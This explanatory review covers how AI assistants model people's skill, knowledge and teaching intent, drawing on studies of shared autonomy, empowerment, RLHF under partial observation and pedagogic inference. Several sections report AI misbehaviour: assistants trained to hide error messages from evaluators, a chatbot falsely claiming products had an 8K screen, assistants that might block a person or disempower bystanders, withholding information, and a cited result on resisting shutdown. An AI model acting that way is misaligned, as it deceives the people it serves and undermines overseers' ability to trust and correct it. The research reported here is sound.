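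In a kitchen with two pots, agents trained by playing with copies of themselves used only the top pot. They waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. These agents had overestimated how quickly and efficiently people would play, but they had also learned habits that no person shared. They would also have coordinated badly with an equally skilled person who had different habits, so the results don't show how much of the problem came from overestimating ability.

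Expecting too little of a partner can also lose points. Suppose the agent in the cooperative example could instead do a job alone for 3 points. It should rely on the person if 8p + (1 − p) is more than 3, where p is the chance that the person makes the right move, so p must be above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. With these payoffs, giving up on a capable partner loses 5 points, while relying on an incapable one loses 2.

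### How skilled a partner to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues faced the same choice when they trained AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant. They tried eight simulated builders as training partners. Two had learned by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, three imitated people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows the share of a house that each of these finished alone: the two reward-seekers, the best imitator, its planning counterpart, and real people.

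| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (first method) | 79% | 99% |
| Reward-seeking (second method) | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each builder and then paired it with all the others. Assistants trained with the overskilled builders did worst, and those trained with the builders closest to human ability did best, so overestimating the person was the more harmful error in this test. The reward-seeking builders also predicted people's individual moves very badly, which may account for some of the harm. But accurate prediction alone was not enough. The best imitator predicted those moves slightly better than its planning counterpart but built too slowly, and the builders that combined imitation with planning produced better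 assistants.

The assistant uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches through possible sequences of actions. An earlier version learned directly from the shared reward, without separate predictions. Its first guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

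AssistanceZero placed about a quarter of the house when working with the chosen simulated builder, and saved the builder about 65 actions. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only four or five. Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. Participants particularly liked that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

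### When help takes over

An assistant can do a task well and still leave the person worse off if they wanted to do it themselves. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of shared control, describes how too little help leaves the user with a high workload, while too much weakens their sense of control.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured this trade-off with 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The arm moved according to

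α · (robot's command) + (1 − α) · (person's command)

so α = 0 left the person in full control of the direction and α = 1 gave it to the robot. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it. Longer paths went with a stronger sense of control (r = 0.52). The robot already knew which object the person wanted, so the loss of control did not come from a misunderstanding. Some trials with a high α combined a nearly optimal path with a sense of control above the neutral point.

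When people could set α themselves, their average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials, near 1 in 20 per cent and at 0 in 5 per cent. The dial started at 0.5, which may have influenced their choices. Collier and colleagues also caution that people with disabilities, the intended users of such arms, may experience control differently.

A coding assistant can avoid taking over by leaving the decisions to the programmer. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in code that people have written. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent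 and each word is 95 per cent predictable, the suggestion runs for 13 words. If a word has a 40 per cent chance of coming next, the assistant stops before it and lets the programmer choose.

In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent less of the accepted text. It has the advantage of not needing to know the programmer's goal. But it also does not estimate their skill, so a beginner who is stuck gets no more help than an expert would at the same point.

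Helping one person can also reduce other people's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in small simulated grids with movable boxes. They counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence over the future than an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the assistant's powers and objective. The figure was highest for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. With the same powers, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in only 27 per cent of grids. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second already allowed for them. An objective that gave equal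 weight to both people's empowerment often restored the bystander's influence, but significantly reduced the user's reward.

In the more recent *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), a robot tries to judge how much help a person needs by estimating the limits of their reasoning as they work together, because help based on the wrong model of the person may be mistimed or too strong. Even a good estimate of ability does not settle who should be in charge. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rules for when an agent should act, ask for information, seek permission or return control, and argues that an agent should respect the limits a user has set even as it gains autonomy.

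## What the person knows and can see

A rational person can choose poorly because they lack a fact, or seem to choose poorly only because the observer lacks a fact that the person has. The rationality level β describes neither case, because it describes how reliably a person picks the option that seems best to them, while knowledge determines which option that is.

In the café example, the person sets out without knowing that the café has closed. Suppose they value coffee at the café at 3 points, coffee at home at 1 and a wasted walk at 0, while someone who only likes walking values the walk at 1 and staying at home at 0. The assistant initially considers these two descriptions equally likely. If it assumes that the person knew about the closure, it will favour the walking description by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by 148 to 1 at β = 5. It might also conclude that the person likes closed cafés.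 If it knows that the person expected the café to be open, it will slightly favour the coffee description. The person did not choose badly, since someone with the same belief and an infinite β would also have set out.

An assistant makes the opposite error when it underestimates what a doctor knows. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has an allergy to a standard drug that is missing from the assistant's records, and doctors always know about it and decline the drug. They also decline it by mistake for 1 in 100 of the other patients. When a doctor declines, the chance of an allergy is then about 50 per cent. An assistant that assumes the doctor knows only what is in the records will leave the chance at 1 per cent and dismiss the choice as a mistake. If it can overrule the doctor, it will give the drug to a patient who has about an even chance of reacting badly to it.

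An assistant that overestimates a person's knowledge may learn the wrong goal, and one that underestimates it may override a sound decision. Steinhardt and Evans warn of both errors. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. That person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

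### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

An assistant can infer the person's beliefs together with their reward function. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that does this for a person choosing where to eat in a simulated town. Each candidate description of the person includes what they like, which places they think are open, how noisy their choices are and how easily they give in to temptation. The program predicts how someone fitting each description would behave, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given the route the person took.

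In one case, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or chosen almost at random. The route suggests that they like noodles a great deal if they firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about their taste for noodles if they knew it was closed. The program therefore treats several combinations of belief and preference as possible, including some that an observer would have ruled out by assuming the person had full knowledge.

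Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, and another 31 to explain why someone had passed one doughnut shop and eaten at another. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible of four kinds of explanation. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation fits the routes only if the tempting food is attractive enough to be a risk but not enough to be the person's first choice. Another 120 people had seen the walker choose the vegetarian café twice before and were told that the walker knew all the facts. They rated temptation highest. The program reasoned much as people do, but the walkers were fictional, so the study could not test whether either was right.

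### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The people whose judgements train language-model assistants often see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when training assumes the evaluator saw everything. The evaluator in the paper sees a log, considers what might have produced it, and rates the work by its average value over those possibilities. Standard RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator on average.

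In their main example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also use a command that discards error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table's figures are for an installation that works half the time.

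| Plan | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure at 50% | Apparent value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If the person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure, they see an even chance of 1 point or −5, an average of −2. A logged failure is worth −4, so the assistant looks better when it hides its failures, and training teaches it to do so. Hiding makes the assistant look worse only when the person's suspicion is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. When Lang and colleagues trained assistants on simulated feedback, the behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

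An assistant's overestimation error is the amount by which its work looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its work looks worse. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better to the evaluator. Hiding failures meets both conditions in this example, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points compared with zero for the best policy.

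Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Suppose the installation works only 10 per cent of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90 per cent. The best plan is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the silent log makes this look worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 and looks worth the same. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see from the log that it hid nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting justifying last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

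They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these problems must occur whenever training selects an inferior policy over the best one. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. An inferior policy that looks better than the best one must therefore have more overestimation error or less underestimation error.

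### Is a suspicious evaluator safer?

In a second example, silence in the log may mean success instead of a hidden failure. An assistant can install NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the default log mentions only failures, so a silent log may mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. A long log that proves success also loses 1 point, because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. The next table shows what the assistant learns to do and how many points it loses compared with the best plan. The trusting evaluator puts the chance of a hidden CUDA failure at 50 per cent and the chance that silence about NumPy means success at 90 per cent. The suspicious evaluator puts them at 90 and 10 per cent.

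| Task and chance of success | Trusting evaluator | Suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hides errors, loses 0.5 | Logs errors, loses nothing |
| CUDA, 10% | Hides errors, loses 4.4 | Makes a poor attempt, loses 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% | Skips the job, loses 2 | Writes a long log, loses 0.5 |

Suspicion does less damage in all three rows, but this depends on what the assistant could do undetected. If it could not skip the NumPy installation, training with the trusting evaluator would produce the best plan, while training with the suspicious one would still waste half a point on proof. In the second row, no level of suspicion leads to the best plan. The designer makes the same error throughout, because training overestimates both evaluators by assuming they saw everything.

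### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

A designer who knows what the evaluator believes can interpret the feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their examples in which standard training had failed. When training accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, it found the best plan in three. In the fourth, the CUDA task with a 50 per cent chance of success and 50 per cent suspicion, the assistant still hid its errors.

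That failure comes from an ambiguity that more feedback cannot remove. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have discarded an error message. If the evaluator thinks the two commands are equally likely, the assistant can learn from their feedback only that the two successes are worth 11 points on average. Both could be worth 11, or success with hidden errors could be worth 111 and success with normal logging −89. An assistant that settled on 111 and −89 would keep hiding errors. The other CUDA test had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

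The NumPy task has no such ambiguity, because other logs have only one possible explanation each, and together they determine the value of skipping the job. The only unknown left in the silent log's rating is the value of a quiet success. In cases like this, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Where the ambiguity remains, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can do more harm than ignoring them, since some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard training would.

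The correction also fails if it underestimates what the evaluator saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. If the designer knows this, training can treat their approval as approval of grasping. But if an evaluator had a second camera and approved because they wanted the hand to stop short of the ball, the same correction would teach the robot to grasp it. Overestimating what the evaluator saw also rewards the assistant for keeping things out of sight, so the gap between appearance and reality can grow during training. Underestimating it does not in itself reward concealment, but it can still teach the wrong goal.

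People rarely form beliefs about everything an assistant did, so Lang and Forré model people's beliefs about a few features. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a video that seems to show a grasp and 2 points to one that seems to show a grasp and a scratched table. A training algorithm with access to the evaluator's beliefs can calculate that a grasp is worth 5 and a scratch −3. It can then score a run in which the hand missed the ball and scratched the table, even if the evaluator would have misjudged that run. If every apparent grasp came with an apparent scratch, the algorithm could calculate only the sum of the two values. In general, it can work out the separate values when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to distinguish all the features that matter.

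The designer does not need to know the person's exact features. A richer set is enough if a linear formula can translate it into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested the idea. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that existing methods of this kind need beliefs specified by hand, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

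### Showing the evaluator what happened next

The alternative is to give the evaluator the missing information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see the full product details. A customer scored −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

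When the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when none did. Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and let the evaluator see the outcome before rating the advice. The true score rose above zero, and the chatbot said that no product met the requirement.

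The simulated outcome can be somewhat inaccurate and still help. It doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Another language model played the customers during training, but people in an online study also got better results from the chatbot trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

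An assistant may have reason to hide information even if it shares the person's goals completely. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither the assistant nor the person sees everything. It defines observation interference as taking an action that leaves the person less informed when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

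Such an assistant often does best to reveal its errors. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the person can then run an experiment that earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the person should not run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and they earn 0.5 points on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes if the person responds optimally.

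An assistant that has private information may need to interfere with what the person sees to pass it on. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions but cannot see which ones are compatible with their other software. The assistant can see this but can't send a message, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can explain, although Emmons and colleagues point out that explanations take time and people may misunderstand them.

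The assistant may also interfere with what the person sees to find out what they want. A person's choice between two computers might reveal a mild preference about the brand of processor, when the assistant needs to know whether they prefer machines built for graphics processing. It could misdescribe one of the computers so that the choice reveals that preference instead. The assistant has no incentive to do this if both sides can communicate freely, or if the person uses their choices to signal what they want.

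A third incentive comes from the person's mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 points and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies the better setting but not how much better it is. With the summary, the person compares an expected 4 points with 0. With the manual, they sometimes face a gap of only 1 point, where a Boltzmann-rational person errs more often. At β = 1, the person earns an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual. At β = 0.5, they earn 3.52 with the summary and 3.71 with the manual. An assistant that overestimates this person's rationality, assuming β = 1 when it is 0.5, would therefore wrongly withhold the manual.

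In another of their games, the assistant withholds more from a less rational person. There are five products, each with two qualities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. A product's value is the sum of its two qualities. The person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of two of them. The assistant can hide products, and it starts with those whose second quality it expects to be lowest. The table shows the average value of the product the person chooses.

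| Products hidden | Person chooses almost at random | Person always picks the best first quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding four products amounts to choosing for the person without using anything they know. If the assistant plans for a perfect chooser and hides one product, a random chooser loses 0.16 points compared with the best plan for them. If it plans for a random chooser and hides four, a perfect chooser loses 0.14. The two losses are almost equal here, so neither error is a safe default. In their simulations, Emmons and colleagues also found that the assistant had more reason to hide products when it had more private information.

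Emmons and colleagues call withholding information interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about what is true. Real users seldom know the policy. They suggest that an assistant could tell users when it is withholding something and let them override that decision.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a supervisor who knows what she wants and an assistant that knows how good its own proposal is, for instance because it has read the code or inspected a workspace she cannot see. The assistant decides whether to act or defer to her, and she decides whether to trust or override it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an earlier result that private information can lead even an assistant with the right goals to resist being switched off.

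## Whether the person is trying to teach

A literal person just pursues a goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach the assistant what the goal is. In Milli and Dragan's grass-and-pavement example, the robot does not know whether it may cross the grass. If crossing is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it may. If crossing is not allowed, both take the pavement.

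A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. Many papers call a pedagogic robot pragmatic, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers imply. For example, if Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob infers that she did not eat them all, because she would have said so if she had.

Both robots conclude that the grass is open if they see the person on it, but they differ when she takes the pavement. Suppose each starts out 50 per cent sure that the grass is open. The literal robot lowers this to 33 per cent, because a literal person would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were open. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were open. The pedagogic robot is therefore wrongly certain that the grass is closed if it is open and she was not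 teaching. The literal robot remains unsure even when the grass is closed and she took the pavement to teach it so.

### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mismatches can never do better than the other. Let U(person, robot) be the average payoff that the two share. The literal robot is defined as the best partner for the literal person, and the pedagogic robot as the best partner for the pedagogic person. The pedagogic person need not be a perfect teacher, but must do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The ranking follows in three steps:

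1. U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because no robot does better with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic robot.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because teaching does not make things worse with a literal robot.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because no robot does better with a literal person than the literal robot.

The proof covers every game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, either points earned or the accuracy of the robot's inference. It also covers more elaborate reasoning, such as when a person teaches a robot that already expects to be taught. The paper describes the pedagogic robot with a literal person as always doing worse than the literal robot with a pedagogic person, but the steps of the proof allow ties. In the grass example, the two robots do equally well with either kind of person if only their best guess counts.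 Both guess "open" after seeing the person on the grass and "closed" after seeing her on the pavement, which is right 75 per cent of the time with a literal person and always right with a pedagogic one.

### What the ranking leaves open

The two mismatches differ in the person as well as the robot. A designer can choose only the robot, so the useful comparison is between two robots paired with the same person. The payoffs below are invented, but they satisfy the ranking.

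| | Person is pedagogic | Person is literal | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Literal robot | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Maximin favours the literal robot for any payoffs that fit the ranking, apart from ties. Minimax regret favours the pedagogic robot here, because the robot loses 6 points if it ignores a teacher and only 1 if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching. On average, the pedagogic robot does better if more than one person in seven is teaching.

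Payoffs of 10, 9, 8 and 1, in ranked order, would reverse this. The literal robot's largest regret would be 1 and the pedagogic robot's would be 7, and the pedagogic robot would do better on average only if more than seven in eight people were teaching. Both sets of payoffs fit the ranking, so a designer who cares about regret or averages has to measure the losses and estimate what share of people teach.

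### Demonstrations from real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own routes, while the other also expected a bonus based on how well another person would do on a new grid after watching them.

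The people trying to teach went out of their way to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the other group, but Ho and colleagues found no difference in the points the two groups earned. A standard learning algorithm that assumed nobody was teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the other group's. This supports the second step of the ranking.

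Milli and Dragan's robots had to pick the right reward function out of the eight. The literal robot used the Boltzmann formula. The pedagogic robot assumed that people were also trying to increase a literal robot's belief in the right reward function. As expected, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

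In simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them were not really teaching, and found that the literal model described 30 per cent of the people in the teaching group better. When they simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

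They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and simply acting from step to step. When everyone taught on half of their steps, the pedagogic robot was 97 per cent accurate. With a separate rate fitted to each person, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so the mixture explains only part of the result. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more.

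People may be better than these robots at allowing for a teacher. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told that the demonstrator was communicating. The second benefit did not detectably depend on whether the demonstrator really was communicating. But observers who are told that a demonstrator is communicating may simply pay closer attention, without drawing the extreme conclusions that a robot with a fixed model would.

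### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic robot the more accurate mixed model of the human did not improve its inferences, even though that model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences.

The paper's example is abstract, but it could describe a robot that watches people make drinks. Of three people who want tea, two reach for the teapot and one for the kettle. Of six people who want coffee, two reach for the kettle and four for the coffee jar. The robot considers two models of human behavior that differ only in how coffee drinkers act. It starts by treating tea and coffee as equally likely.

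| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinker reaches for the kettle | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee drinker reaches for the jar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the nine actions, given the goals | 0.33% | 0.08% |
| Probability of the nine goals, given the actions | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and predicts the actions four times as well. But the teapot and the jar reveal the goal under either model, so only the kettle matters for inference. With model A, the robot thinks someone who reaches for the kettle is equally likely to want either drink. With model B, it puts the chance of coffee at two thirds, which matches the data. (The paper's formula for the last figure contains a slip that would give 9.9 per cent and undo the result.)

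The robot's prior is partly at fault in this example. Two thirds of the people wanted coffee, and model B's error about coffee drinkers offsets the robot's error about how common they are. With the correct prior, model A would also give better inferences. But a correct prior does not always solve the problem, because a model can predict behaviour well by capturing details unrelated to the goal, such as how fast people move. To find out whether a human model is safe for learning goals, a designer therefore has to test it on cases where the goals are already known.

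### The case for expecting a teacher

Before Milli and Dragan's paper, Fisac, Gates and colleagues worked out how a robot should behave if it expects a noisily rational person to teach it (*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, 2017). They simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes, where only the person knew which one. In one case, a person who wants soup pauses instead of chopping spinach. A robot that expects to be taught infers that she does not want salad, since someone who did would have added the spinach.

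When the person's β was 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time if the person taught and the robot expected teaching, but only 46 per cent of the time if the person did not teach and the robot did not expect it. At β = 1 the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so teaching helped little when the person was very noisy. The robot's expectation was correct in both pairings, so these figures do not show what happens when the robot is wrong about the person.

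Even a robot that correctly expects to be taught may misunderstand what it is taught. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or blue button to ask for an object of that colour. The person and the robot could also agree that each button means the other colour, and this code would work just as well. If the person uses one code and the robot assumes the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on the obvious code, but the robot can't work out that choice from the mathematics alone.

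### A literal robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that the literal robot has a more serious flaw. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

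Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of b, and assumes that the person is literal and perfectly rational. Someone who wants the wide shape must put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put it in either place, so she puts it at the side half the time. If the robot sees her put it at the side, the probability of the wide shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

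Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It cannot come from underestimating the person's rationality, because the calculation already sets β to infinity.

The robot will build the wide shape only if this probability exceeds one half, which requires b > 1/3. At b = 0.2, for example, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. So if she wants the wide shape, she cannot get it. Each choice of the side doubles the odds in favour of the wide shape, so several would eventually change the robot's decision, but here she has only one.

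Their remedy is for the robot to reason through several imagined partners. It starts with a literal person and works out how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond to her. It then imagines a second person who anticipates that response, and interprets the real person's move as hers. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, these are the points the second person could expect:

| | Puts her block at the side | Puts her block on top |
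|---|---|---|
| Wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top, because the imagined robot is then less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape, so the real robot puts its own block there too.

The signal depends on a small difference in payoffs. If the imagined robot's β rises from 1 to 5, the advantage of starting with the top falls from 0.44 points to 0.07, and only an extremely rational person would reliably act on it. If the imagined robot were perfect, the advantage would disappear, because a person who wants the tall shape would get it either way.

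Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if each goal has its own best actions and the person loses nothing by signalling a goal. Their program checks both conditions first and reports failure if one action would have to signal two goals. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each partner has.

They tested the method by calculating the robots' beliefs in the block-building task for a range of priors and values of β. As the person's assumed rationality (β) rose, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape levelled off at the ceiling, while the pedagogic robot's approached certainty, even from a starting belief of only 1 per cent if β was high enough. The test had only two goals and two moves, and no human participants.

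### If the person is not teaching after all

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome "regardless of modeling accuracy". They give no results for a pedagogic robot with a literal person, but these can be calculated from their payoffs. The table shows the average points when b is 0.2 and one person in five actually wants the wide shape.

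| | Person is pedagogic | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 2 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pedagogic robot loses points with a literal person who wants the tall shape. Half the time she happens to put her block at the side, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape. Each robot's largest regret is 0.4 points, so the two tie on minimax regret. The literal robot has the smaller largest regret when b is below 0.2, and the pedagogic robot does when b is between 0.2 and 1/3. Above 1/3, the two robots behave identically. Measured by the points people end up with, assuming a teacher is therefore not always better when the robot's model of the person is wrong.

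The claim about control is better supported. In this example the pedagogic robot puts its block at the side whatever the person does, so her own block decides the shape. A robot with that fixed rule would do just as well without inferring anything. The literal robot does respond to her move, but every response leads to the tall shape. With practice, a person who wants the wide shape could learn to get it from the pedagogic robot, but not from the literal one.

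This control helps when the robot's prior is wrong. If half of all people want the wide shape but the literal robot still believes only a fifth do, it averages 1 point. The pedagogic robot averages 1.5 points with literal people and 2 with pedagogic people.

Even the maximin argument for the literal robot depends on averaging over what people want. With the literal robot, everyone who wants the wide shape gets 0 points. The pedagogic robot does worst with literal people who want the tall shape, and they still get 1 point on average. A designer who applies maximin to people's goals as well as to whether they are trying to teach would therefore choose the pedagogic robot.

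### When people know they are communicating

Assuming that a person is trying to teach is less risky when their input can only be meant as communication. Someone who wants a program to find phone numbers might give it the example 123-7890. A literal program could return a rule that matches any text, since that rule fits the example. A pedagogic program treats the example as one a helpful user chose to convey the rule. A helpful user is unlikely to have chosen it to mean "any text", so the program returns a rule that matches three digits, a dash and four digits.

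In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce patterns by placing a few symbols on a grid. After each symbol, the robot showed its best guess at the pattern. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogic robot, and 77 per cent found it easier to work with. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), people describing text patterns also needed fewer examples with a pedagogic program.

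These people could adapt to each robot as they went. To remove that advantage, *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) replayed the examples from both studies to both kinds of program. The table shows how often each program found the right answer.

| Examples people originally gave to | Literal program | Pedagogic program |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot (grid patterns) | 64% | 75% |
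| Pedagogic robot (grid patterns) | 15% | 92% |
| Literal program (text patterns) | 28% | 88% |
| Pedagogic program (text patterns) | 13% | 82% |

The second and fourth rows are unfair to the literal program, because people stopped giving examples once the pedagogic program had understood. The first and third rows are better evidence, because those users had chosen their examples while working with a literal partner, and the pedagogic program still did better. However, everyone in these studies was trying to communicate, so the studies show the harm of ignoring a teacher but not of assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't.

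Taking a teacher literally can also make an agent behave strangely. If it treats the teacher's praise as points to collect, it may learn to repeat the praised steps in a loop without finishing the task. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that researchers in earlier studies often saw such loops, and got better results when the agent treated praise as a comment on its behaviour.

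Telling people that an AI system will learn from them can change what they do. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people decide whether to accept proposed splits of a small sum of money. Across five experiments, those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even when this left them with less. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change persisted after participants learned that the training had stopped. An assistant therefore can't assume that people will go back to acting literally once it stops learning from them.

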